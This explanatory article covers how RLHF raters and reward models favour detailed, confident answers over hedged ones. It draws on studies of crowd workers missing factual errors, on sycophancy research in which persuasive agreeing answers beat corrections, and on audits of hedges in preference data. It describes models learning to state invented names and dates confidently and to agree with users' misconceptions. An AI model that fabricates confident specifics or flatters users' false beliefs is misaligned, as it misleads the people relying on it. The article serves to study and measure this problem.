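# Rater and reward-model preference for detailed, confident answers over hedged ones

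## How judgements of answers become a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from judgements about which of two answers is better. People make some of these judgements and other models make the rest. Both often favour answers that are longer, more specific and free of doubt, and people miss many factual errors when they choose. If a judge prefers a confident, made-up answer to an honest "I'm not sure", training on that judgement makes such made-up answers more likely. How much more likely depends partly on the people and partly on the method that turns their choices into training.

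In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. After this stage alone, it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the untuned Llama 3.1 405B, which was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

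Those later stages began with a recipe that OpenAI set out for its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train the model on example questions with good answers (about 10,000 for InstructGPT). They then collect comparisons between answers and train a second model to predict which answer people prefer (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step). Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to Lambert, the preference stage mostly shapes style. Hedging only partly fits that description, because "I'm not sure" affects the tone of an answer but is also a claim about what the model knows.

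A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt and draws from them, so the same prompt can produce different answers. To make a comparison, the developer draws two answers and shows them to a rater, a person who scores answers or picks the better of two. Some raters are crowd workers, hired online without subject knowledge, and others are expert raters, who have the knowledge or training to check the answers. The rater might use a five-point scale running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a single bit, which leaves a preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label marking the one the rater chose.

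That label shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often incorrect.

### The library question

An invented example makes the difficulty easier to see. Somebody asks a chatbot who designed the public library in the small town of Ellerby Cross, and when it opened. There is no such town, but suppose its records name Edith Marlowe as the architect and 1926 as the year. Here are three possible answers:

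- Answer S: "Arthur James Whitlock designed the Ellerby Cross library, which opened on 14 May 1923."
- Answer H: "I think the library opened some time in the 1920s, but I'm not sure who designed it."
- Answer T: "Edith Marlowe designed it, and it opened in 1926."

S and H come from the same model, which has learned the approximate decade but nothing about the architect. T comes from a model that has seen the town's records. Whitlock's name and the exact day in May are therefore unsupported specifics, meaning names, dates, numbers or citations that a model gives without having learned that they are true. An unsupported specific can be right by luck, but these two are wrong.

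"I think" and "I'm not sure" in answer H are hedges, wording that signals doubt (some papers call them weakeners). The opposite of a hedge is a strengthener, such as "I'm certain that". S and T contain neither, so both are plain statements. S probably still sounds surer than T, because people don't usually give a middle name and a day of the month unless they have looked them up. Assertiveness is how confident an answer sounds to a reader overall, whether or not it is right. Researchers can measure it separately from quality. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, by whatever criteria they thought important, while another group scored assertiveness on a separate scale.

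A rater who has never heard of Ellerby Cross can see from the text that S answers both halves of the question, while H answers only one, and that S is more precise, while H admits doubt. The rater can't see whether Arthur James Whitlock ever lived, or whether the model had any grounds for naming him. H even seems to support S, because 1923 falls in the 1920s. A rater comparing S with T is slightly better off, because the two answers give different architects and years and can't both be right, which gives the rater a reason to check. But the model that wrote S and H is unlikely to produce T, so its developer will usually collect comparisons of S with H.

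Hosking and colleagues note that spotting a refusal is straightforward, while checking facts takes significantly more effort. They also found that crowd workers missed more errors in assertive text. The usual measure of how well raters catch errors is the detection rate, the share of false statements that a rater notices.

The rater can't verify the doubt in H either. A model that could reliably name the library's builder, but hedged out of habit, could produce the same sentence. Always preferring the hedged answer would therefore be a mistake too, since it would reward vagueness even when the model could answer correctly. The property worth rewarding is calibration, the agreement between the confidence expressed in answers and how often answers with that confidence are right. If a model says "I'm about 70 per cent sure" a hundred times and is right around seventy times, it is well calibrated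 at that level. A single answer or pair of answers is never enough to establish this.

### From choices to scores

Raters can't read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers fit a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to give any answer a single score. The usual construction takes a language model and adds a small layer that reads off one number after the end of the answer. The link between scores and choices is a formula from the statistics of paired contests, the Bradley-Terry model:

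$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B for the same prompt, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function, which raises 2.718… to the power in brackets. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 for answer A gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected). A pair therefore adds a large loss when the reward model gave the rejected answer a high probability of winning.

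The formula can also convert a rate of choice into a gap in score. If raters pick A over B 70 times in 100, the gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The gap is the same whether they picked A because they checked the archive or because they liked the sound of a full date. The score also applies to the whole answer, so a false date and the clear prose around it aren't scored separately.

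Preference labels also constrain only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a pair of two good answers and a pair of two bad ones can look alike. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) draw from the same family of results the more worrying conclusion that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, and that an incidental feature of the answers can be indistinguishable from one that matters. Suppose that in some set of pairs the answers with exact dates were usually also the accurate ones. A reward model that scores exactness would then fit the labels about as well as one that scores accuracy. Pairs like S and H would distinguish the two models, but only if whoever labelled them knew that Whitlock was invented.

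### From scores to a changed model

In the last step, the model being trained, now called the policy, answers new prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce the ones that scored well. No person has to read the answers, and any preference the reward model learned from its raters now applies to text they never saw.

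Training that maximised only the reward could move the policy far from the model it started as, so developers subtract a penalty for that movement. They maximise the average reward minus β (beta) times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

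This trade-off has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Here x is the prompt and y is one possible answer. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, r(x, y) is the answer's reward, and π*(y | x) is its probability under the best possible policy. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible answer, so that the new probabilities add up to one. There are too many possible answers to compute Z(x) directly, which is one reason developers approach the solution gradually through reinforcement learning.

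Together, the two formulas imply that a mild preference among raters can become near-uniform behaviour in the model. If two answers start out equally likely and the reward model captures the raters' 70–30 preference for A exactly, the ratio of A to B in the trained policy is (70/30) raised to the power 1/β. Considering just these two answers, the policy matches the raters when β is 1, giving A 70 per cent of the time. It gives A about 84 per cent of the time when β is 0.5 and over 99.9 per cent when β is 0.1. These figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment, and real training only approximates the ideal policy.

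The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth and colleagues note, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore agree on the order of every pair of answers and still produce different policies. Because of the multiplication, an answer to the library question that starts with a probability close to zero stays close to zero unless its reward is enormous. If the model has no knowledge of Edith Marlowe, preference training can hardly steer it to answer T, but it can shift the balance between S and H. Whether training favours the invention depends on how often raters catch it and how they rate the hedge.

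Some developers skip the separate reward model and use Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the same preference pairs. The method scores each answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training. Training applies the same Bradley-Terry formula to these scores and raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

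### Where people still do the judging

Developers have nearly stopped using human labels in some parts of the process. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert reports that models now write most of the example answers for the first stage because they do it better at scale than most human writers. The picture is more mixed for preference labels. These can also come from AI judges, which are general language models prompted to compare or score answers. Academic work finds that AI labels perform comparably to human ones, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI has used them for years by asking a model which of two answers better fits a written principle. Yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public.

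Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. For the errors discussed here, this seems to understate human bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise, but if most raters miss the same kind of false detail, more labels from the same raters won't correct the mistake.

Open recipes give more exact detail. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes preference training on a dataset of comparisons called HelpSteer3, human votes from Arena (a public site where users compare anonymous models' answers side by side), and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same data. In both cases, the reward model is of a newer, generative kind that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. It works much like an AI judge, but it was trained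 partly on human choices. For the earlier *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the developers trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. Some had human annotations, and the developers generated others, for instance by inducing a stronger model to write a bad answer and pairing it with a good answer from a weaker model.

Developers have gone furthest in replacing preferences where a program can check the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the RLHF objective with a different source of reward. The policy is rewarded for solving a mathematics problem correctly, for example, so no rater has to compare answers. Even then, developers tend to bring preferences back at the end of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model mainly on checkable problems, but according to Lambert, the final stage mixed these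 with reward models for general preferences.

Rubrics fall between checkable rewards and plain preference. They are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt, and an AI judge marks each answer against them. A rubric for the library question could include "names Edith Marlowe as the architect", which answer S would fail, but whoever writes that criterion has to know the architect's name. One of the rubric-writing prompts that Lambert reprints, for science questions, takes an ideal reference answer as input. For many questions people ask chatbots, no reference answer is available, and a judge has to choose between answers like S and H from the two texts alone.

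## Testing whether raters notice factual errors

A developer can test whether raters notice factual errors by planting errors or by using expert labels. To plant errors, the developer falsifies some answers known to be correct and counts how many of the changes raters notice. To use expert labels, the developer leaves the model's answers unchanged, asks crowd workers to mark the errors, and compares their marks with those of people who have checked every claim.

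A tester who plants errors knows how many there are to find, but planted errors may be much easier or harder to spot than the model's own. Planting can also fail. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked GPT-4 to write answers containing mistakes and found that some of the answers contained none, so they reviewed the whole set by hand. The supposedly correct versions need checking too, because a rater who finds a real mistake in one will appear to have raised a false alarm.

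Expert labels cover the mistakes the model actually makes, but finding those mistakes can take a lot of checking. If one answer in five contains an error, experts have to check 300 answers to collect 60 faulty ones. At one in twenty, the same work yields 15. Experts also miss errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked a set of summaries that people had already annotated for errors, using a language model to suggest candidates and human reviewers to judge them. The count of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of the 500 summaries labelled as consistent with their source turned out not to be. An error that both the experts and the crowd miss is left out of the calculation, which makes the crowd's detection rate look higher than it is.

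Agreement between experts doesn't guarantee that their labels are correct either. The label check in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found 19 replies that two raters had both marked as incorrect, although the replies only asked for missing information or declined to answer, and the rubric had a separate category for such replies.

### What crowd workers missed

Hosking and colleagues used expert labels. They began with ten types of error that could apply to almost any task: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claims to be a person or to do things a chatbot can't, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format or length, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction. Crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific marked each type as present or absent in 900 texts. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were human-written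 references. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and giving how-to instructions. A different group gave the same texts an overall score without seeing the list of errors.

The researchers then used Lasso regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks weak effects to exactly zero, to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual error and misrepresentation had much smaller ones. The other four types were the rarest, each occurring in under 1 per cent of texts, so the result doesn't show that raters are indifferent to, for example, harmful content.

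The regression can't establish that raters don't care much about facts. Crowd workers labelled the factual errors, and they agreed with each other less about these than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Noisy labels pull a regression weight towards zero. The people giving overall scores may also have cared about factual errors but missed them.

An attention check gave another reason to doubt the labels. Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated these below the genuine answer over 97 per cent of the time, so most were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge everything else about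 it.

The researchers tested whether authoritative-sounding answers appear more accurate than they are by adding hidden instructions to the prompts. One told the model to answer cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic, and another to answer assertively, as if it knew the topic well. Two more varied the complexity of the language. As before, separate groups of workers rated the 1,500 new answers. The researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates.

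| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors | Misrepresentation: crowd | Misrepresentation: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None added | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd workers found the most factual errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones. The authors' ranking was the reverse, and they found twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones.

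These error rates set an upper limit on the share of errors the crowd detected. If every error the crowd marked was real and the authors' sample was typical, the crowd caught about 21 per cent of the factual errors in ordinary answers (4.3 divided by 20.3) and 9 per cent in assertive ones. The true figures would be lower if some of the marks were false alarms. The crowd figures combine several workers' marks by majority, so a single worker who spotted an error could be outvoted. But the workers had more help than most raters get, since their instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They may not have had much time to do this. Each pair of answers paid £0.60, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes.

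The experiment has some weaknesses. The experts were the authors, who knew what they hoped to find, and they describe their labels as not strictly unbiased. They labelled 300 examples, or about 60 for each of the five versions of the prompt if divided evenly, so an error rate of 20 per cent amounts to about a dozen answers. Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction made answers shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, and raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent. The table leaves out refusals, and including them doesn't change the conclusions much, but the remaining cautious answers still differ from the ordinary ones in more than their hedging. This is less of a problem when comparing ordinary and assertive answers, and the crowd did worse on the assertive ones.

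Across all the answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Hosking and colleagues leave open whether sounding assertive raises the scores or good answers sound more assertive. Either way, assertiveness and quality are hard to separate when training on the scores.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

A rater can notice an error and still prefer the answer that contains it. Preference pairs record only the choice, so their value for training depends on whether raters notice errors and whether they then count those errors against the answer. Wu and Aji planted errors in answers and measured which answers raters chose.

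The researchers had GPT-4 answer 40 questions that needed no specialist knowledge, each in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, some had one or several factual errors, and some were factually correct but written in the English of a language learner. Each kind of answer was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. For instance, an answer about stress recommended meditation guided by "a professional like John Zen". Major errors were false facts and bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day or taking up "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute-playing.

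Wu and Aji compared every type of answer with every other, in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons. They recruited 377 crowd workers to pick the better answer or declare a tie, and made them wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons. These experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was more in reading English than in the subjects of the questions. Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which come from chess and have the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. Every type starts at 1000, and a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

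| Type of answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd rated longer answers with several major errors (1025) above short correct ones (970), which implies that the longer answer would win about 58 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Experts rated the short correct answers higher, at 1029 against 892, which gives them about a 69 per cent chance of winning. The experts made only 200 comparisons across 12 types, so each rating rests on about 30, and a win rate from 30 comparisons is uncertain by some 18 percentage points either way. The reversal is more believable because the expert ratings also fall steadily as the errors get worse.

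Length explains part of the crowd's choice. Among the 100-word answers, the crowd preferred correct ones to those with major errors, but the margin implies that they would choose the correct answer only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for experts. A lack of reference books is unlikely to explain this, because raters could recognise bad advice such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day for stress without looking it up. Some workers may not have read closely, and others may have noticed the bad advice but chosen the answer for its other qualities. Raters were asked to pick the better answer, so their choices don't show which of these happened. When Wu and Aji later asked about accuracy separately, crowd workers remained indecisive.

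The row for one minor error is closer to the library question, because Whitlock is an invented name in an otherwise plausible answer. Here the experts hardly did better than the crowd: their ratings imply that the correct answer would win 54 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the crowd. A reward model that captured the experts' preference exactly would score the correct answer only about 0.14 higher. If hedging lowers an answer's score by more than that with the same raters, they will on balance favour the answer with the invented name.

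### When the false answer argues its case

Hosking and colleagues told workers to look things up. But in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) told crowd workers not to check outside sources, because the researchers wanted to see how well people judge answers in areas where they aren't experts.

The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. Workers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed with the user persuasively. To make the choice difficult, the researchers sampled 4,096 agreeing answers for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model (also called a preference model) scored highest. Five workers judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons.

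Sharma and colleagues divided the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability that the model Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "An object at rest has no energy" is at the easiest level, and "Georgia produces the most peaches in the U.S." is at the hardest. Workers tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the difficulty rose. The scale is rough because Claude 2 gave 76 per cent of the claims less than a 1 per cent chance of being true, and the researchers acknowledge that a few of the supposed misconceptions may be correct.

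Even so, the workers had one advantage over a rater comparing answers S and H to the library question, because in every pair one answer openly contradicted the other.

### Measurements on later models

All three experiments used answers from models of 2023 or earlier, which made different errors from today's models and probably more of them. Two studies from 2025 used newer answers. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 American adults true, slightly false and badly false versions of answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Participants rated the true versions highest and the badly false ones lowest on a five-point accuracy scale, so people can tell the difference on average when asked directly about accuracy. The average ratings don't show how many false answers participants failed to notice.

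*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, comes closer to real rating conditions. The researchers had 475 Prolific workers judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users were accurate. Workers could search online and averaged about 25 sentences an hour. Their judgments matched careful reference labels 75.1 per cent of the time, or 80.6 per cent by majority vote.

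That accuracy is measured over all sentences, so it isn't a detection rate, even though it sounds far better than the figures from Hosking and colleagues. If 20 of 100 sentences are false, a rater who catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 13 true ones is right 75 times. A rater who catches 16 and wrongly flags 21 is also right 75 times, with double the detection rate. A rater who marked every sentence as accurate would be right 80 times. The DeepMind result does show that ordinary raters still make many mistakes when they can search and have over two minutes for each sentence, but it can't show how many of those mistakes were false sentences they missed.

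*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) reports a laboratory study that recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read model-written text. Their responses to false and true words differed only when they correctly recognised the false content. If the same is true of raters, they mostly never registered the errors they leave unmarked, and urging them to take errors more seriously would help only if it also made them check for errors.

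None of this gives developers a current detection rate they could adopt. Rates also depend on the raters, the pay, the subject and the time allowed, so anyone collecting preference data is better off measuring their own raters' detection rate.

### Building a planted-error test

The test starts with questions whose answers the tester can verify. Each question needs a correct answer and a copy that differs only in a planted error. Nahar and colleagues' method is a good model for checking the copies. They verified every version by hand, then kept a question only if two language models agreed that neither of its two false versions was consistent with the true one. They also rotated the versions so that each participant saw nine questions, three in each condition, with only one version of each answer.

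The kinds of error matter as much as the number of errors, because raters can miss different kinds for different reasons. The table gives an example of each kind from the library question.

| Kind of error | Example | What a miss suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Absurdity | It opened in 1926 on the sea bed. | The rater didn't read the answer. |
| Contradiction | It opened in 1926 and marked its fiftieth anniversary in 1966. | The rater read it without comparing the dates. |
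| Checkable falsehood | It opened in 1936, though the town's website gives 1926. | The rater didn't look it up. |
| Unsupported specific | Arthur James Whitlock designed it, and only a paper archive names the architect. | The rater may have had no way to find out. |

Averaging detection rates across error types would hide which errors raters miss. Studies of AI checkers show how much these rates can vary, although people may miss different errors. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, report that Gemini 3.0 Pro recovered 75 per cent of absurd insertions in documents but only half of the reversed meanings. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), neither of the two models tested caught any reversed trends, though one caught around 70 per cent of invalid statistical claims.

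The absurd errors also serve as an attention check, which is useful even with experienced workers. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) screened its crowd workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing a simple, visible check, but only 24 per cent passed. Hosking and colleagues had far more attentive workers, so their results are easier to interpret as a failure to spot errors. Testers should report results with and without the workers who fail the check, since in real data collection those workers' labels may end up in the training set too.

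Errors also need to appear at different points in the answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. Raters skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the answer they went on to reject. They may therefore miss an error in the last sentence because they did not read that far.

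Twenty items per rater seems a sensible limit. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that people judging news texts became less accurate after about 30 in a row, although few participants can have judged that many, since the 1,054 of them made only 2,318 judgements in total. It also helps to spread the planted errors thinly through the raters' ordinary work, because a rater who finds a mistake in every other answer will start looking for them, and the detection rate will then be too high.

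Around 100 planted errors of each kind is a reasonable target. If raters catch 40 of 100, with one judgement for each, the usual 95 per cent margin is about 10 percentage points either way. Having five people judge each of 20 errors also produces 100 judgements, but the estimate is less precise because an error that fools one rater tends to fool others. With a correlation of 0.3 between judgements of the same error, the margin grows to about 14 points. If raters catch 40 per cent of errors in cautious answers and 30 per cent in assertive ones, a tester needs roughly 350 independent judgements of each to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference. But a planted test can hold the false claim fixed while changing only the tone, which wasn't possible with the hidden instructions in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

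One group of raters should mark errors and another should choose the better answer, because looking for errors changes the overall scores people give. For the group marking errors, the raw rate needs a correction for guessing. Let H be the share of planted errors that raters flag and F the share of correct versions that they flag anyway. If raters who miss an error still flag the answer as often as they would a correct one, the share they really detect is

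$$d = \frac{H - F}{1 - F}$$

Raters who flag 40 per cent of the planted errors and 15 per cent of the correct versions are detecting about 29 per cent.

In the group choosing between answers, raters who see no difference between the correct and altered versions should split evenly. So if the correct version wins a share P of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, the error determined the choice in a share 2P − 1 of them. A win rate of 60 per cent means the error determined one choice in five. If this share is well below the detection rate, raters can find the errors but either don't notice them in ordinary rating or don't let them affect the choice. If both are low, the raters need more knowledge, more time or better tools.

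Wu and Aji's ratings give a rough idea of what to expect, although their correct and false answers differed in other ways besides the errors. For several major errors in a 100-word answer, the calculation gives about 19 per cent for crowd workers and 65 per cent for experts. For one minor error, it gives 5 per cent for crowd workers and 7 per cent for experts.

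## Testing whether raters mark down hedges and favour length

If a minor factual error decides only one choice in fifteen or twenty, other qualities of the answers must decide most of the rest. A developer who already has many preference pairs can compare the wording of the chosen and rejected answers to estimate how much hedging and length contribute, without hiring raters.

### Counting hedges in a preference dataset

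The audit starts with a list of phrases to search for. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compiled theirs from the replies of nine language models. They gave the models exam questions, usually asking how certain the model was, then read the replies and wrote search patterns for the hedges and strengtheners they found. After each round they checked a random sample of 100 by hand, and they needed six rounds to get the accuracy above 90 per cent. The final list had 105 hedges and 76 strengtheners.

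A careless search can miscount some of the most common entries. "Completely certain" is a strengthener, but it also occurs inside the hedge "not completely certain", so a search that ignores the "not" counts doubt as certainty. "It is possible" is a hedge in "it is possible that Marlowe designed it", but not in "it is possible to visit on Sundays". An auditor who borrows a list should check it by hand on the new dataset.

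Zhou and colleagues searched four public datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of web-research answers, its comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a set of synthetic pairs. They expected strengtheners to be more common in the chosen texts, but found them in 2.72 per cent of chosen texts and 2.95 per cent of rejected ones. Hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of chosen texts and 5.02 per cent of rejected ones. Both differences were statistically significant.

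When the researchers compared the types of text directly, raters chose plain text 9 per cent more often than text with strengtheners. They chose hedged text 9 per cent less often than plain text and 8 per cent less often than text with strengtheners. So these raters disliked hedges, but they didn't favour strengtheners either. Adding "I'm certain" to answer S in the library question would not make them more likely to choose it, because it already has the plain style they prefer.

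The gaps are small. If no pair had two hedged answers, the counts imply that a hedged answer won about 47 per cent of the time against an unhedged one. If both answers hedged in 2 per cent of pairs, the figure falls to 45 per cent. In the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to a penalty of 0.1 to 0.2. Wu and Aji's raters deducted roughly 0.1 for one minor factual error. The comparison is rough because the raters and answers were different, but it suggests that raters can penalise a hedge about as much as a minor factual error.

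### Allowing for correctness

We can't tell from counts whether raters object to the hedge or to the answer that contains it, because models may hedge more when they are more likely to be wrong. On Zhou and colleagues' exam questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53 per cent of the time and answers with hedges 32 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

At those accuracies, a rater with no opinion about hedging would choose a strengthened answer over a hedged one about 60 per cent of the time, if the rater always knew which answers were right and picked at random when both were right or both were wrong. That is a wider gap than the one in the preference datasets. Even raters who acted on correctness in only a fifth to two-fifths of their choices would produce the whole 8 per cent difference. The exam questions were not the prompts in the datasets, so the calculation doesn't show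 that correctness accounts for the difference. But the raw counts are compatible with raters who have nothing against hedges.

To test whether raters mark down hedges, an auditor needs to know which answers were correct. In an invented example, experts have checked both answers in 1,000 pairs, where one answer is hedged and the other is plain.

| Which answers were correct | Pairs | Hedged answer chosen |
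|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 600 | 300 (50%) |
| Only the plain answer | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| Only the hedged answer | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 460 (46%) |

When the two answers were equally correct, raters chose the hedged one exactly half the time, so they showed no dislike of hedging itself. They chose the hedged answer only 46 per cent of the time overall because hedged answers were wrong more often.

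Regression makes the same comparison with several features at once. It splits the gap between two answers' Bradley-Terry scores into parts:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = b_C C + b_H H + b_S S + b_L L$$

P(A) is the probability that the rater chooses answer A over answer B. C is 1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is correct, and 0 if both or neither are correct. H and S work the same way for hedges and strengtheners, and L is the difference in length. The regression estimates the four weights, and b_H is the effect of a hedge when the answers are equal in correctness, strengtheners and length. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so hard questions don't distort the comparison as they would if the auditor pooled answers to different prompts.

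Hedges are rare, so the audit needs many pairs. Distinguishing a 47 per cent win rate from an even split takes about 1,070 pairs in which only one answer contains a hedge. At the rates Zhou and colleagues found, at most 9.5 per cent of pairs qualify, so the auditor would have to search more than 11,000 pairs and then have over 2,000 answers checked.

Mistakes in the checking tend to exaggerate the measured bias. If experts overlook some errors in hedged answers, raters' justified rejections of those answers will look like a penalty for hedging. Labelling answers only "correct" or "incorrect" also works badly for answer H, because raters may reject it for leaving half the question unanswered, whatever they think of "I'm not sure". Recording whether each part of the question got a right answer, a wrong one or none would make it possible to separate the effect of incompleteness from the effect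 of hedging in the regression.

### How people respond to doubt

Zhou and colleagues also tested how hedges affect people who can't judge the answer for themselves. They recruited 25 Americans and showed each of them 106 questions about little-known capital cities. Participants saw only the opening words of a fictional AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer 89 per cent of the time when it opened with a strengthener (an explicit claim of certainty), 86 per cent when it was a plain statement and about 10 per cent when it was hedged.

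The average for hedges hides large differences between mild expressions of doubt and admissions of ignorance. Participants relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time and "Maybe it's" 16 per cent, but on "I think it's" 44 per cent and "I believe it's" 64 per cent. With 25 participants, one person's decision moves these figures by 4 points, but the differences are much larger. An auditor should count mild and strong hedges separately, because if most hedges in a dataset are "I think", a combined average could hide a heavy penalty for "I'm not sure".

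People can rely less on a hedged answer without liking it less, though. Someone who looks up a capital city after reading "I'm not sure" has used the hedge sensibly and may be grateful for it.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, asked people to forecast uncertain events with the help of advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mark advisers down for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely. This suggests that the "I'm not sure" in answer H would lower its rating more than "some time in the 1920s" would. It also suggests that a model could express doubt in ways that raters don't penalise, for example by giving a probability. But the participants were forecasting events that nobody could know in advance, whereas someone asking who designed a library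 may expect a definite answer.

People can also learn to value hedges when they find out which answers were right. In a second version of Zhou and colleagues' experiment, participants saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and received feedback each time. When only wrong answers had hedges and only right answers had strengtheners, participants took about 20 rounds to learn the pattern. After that, they relied on answers with strengtheners 99 per cent of the time and on hedged answers about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers had removed the worst-performing fifth of participants, which makes the learning look somewhat better than it was.

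Another group received five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and relied on such answers 73 per cent of the time. The experience still affected them after Marvin's expressions of confidence became accurate. They then made the right decision 86 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent in a group for whom Marvin had at first been too hesitant.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, had mock jurors compare a witness who was sure of everything with one who admitted doubt about a minor detail. The jurors found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both had got the detail wrong, after which they found the other witness more credible. A rater comparing S with H rarely learns of such an error, so S keeps the advantage of its confidence.

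### A reward model trained on the same data

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the four datasets in the audit. They asked for the capitals of various countries and used 30 common openings as the replies. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these averages correspond to win rates of about 96 per cent for plain statements over strengtheners and 93 per cent for strengtheners over hedges.

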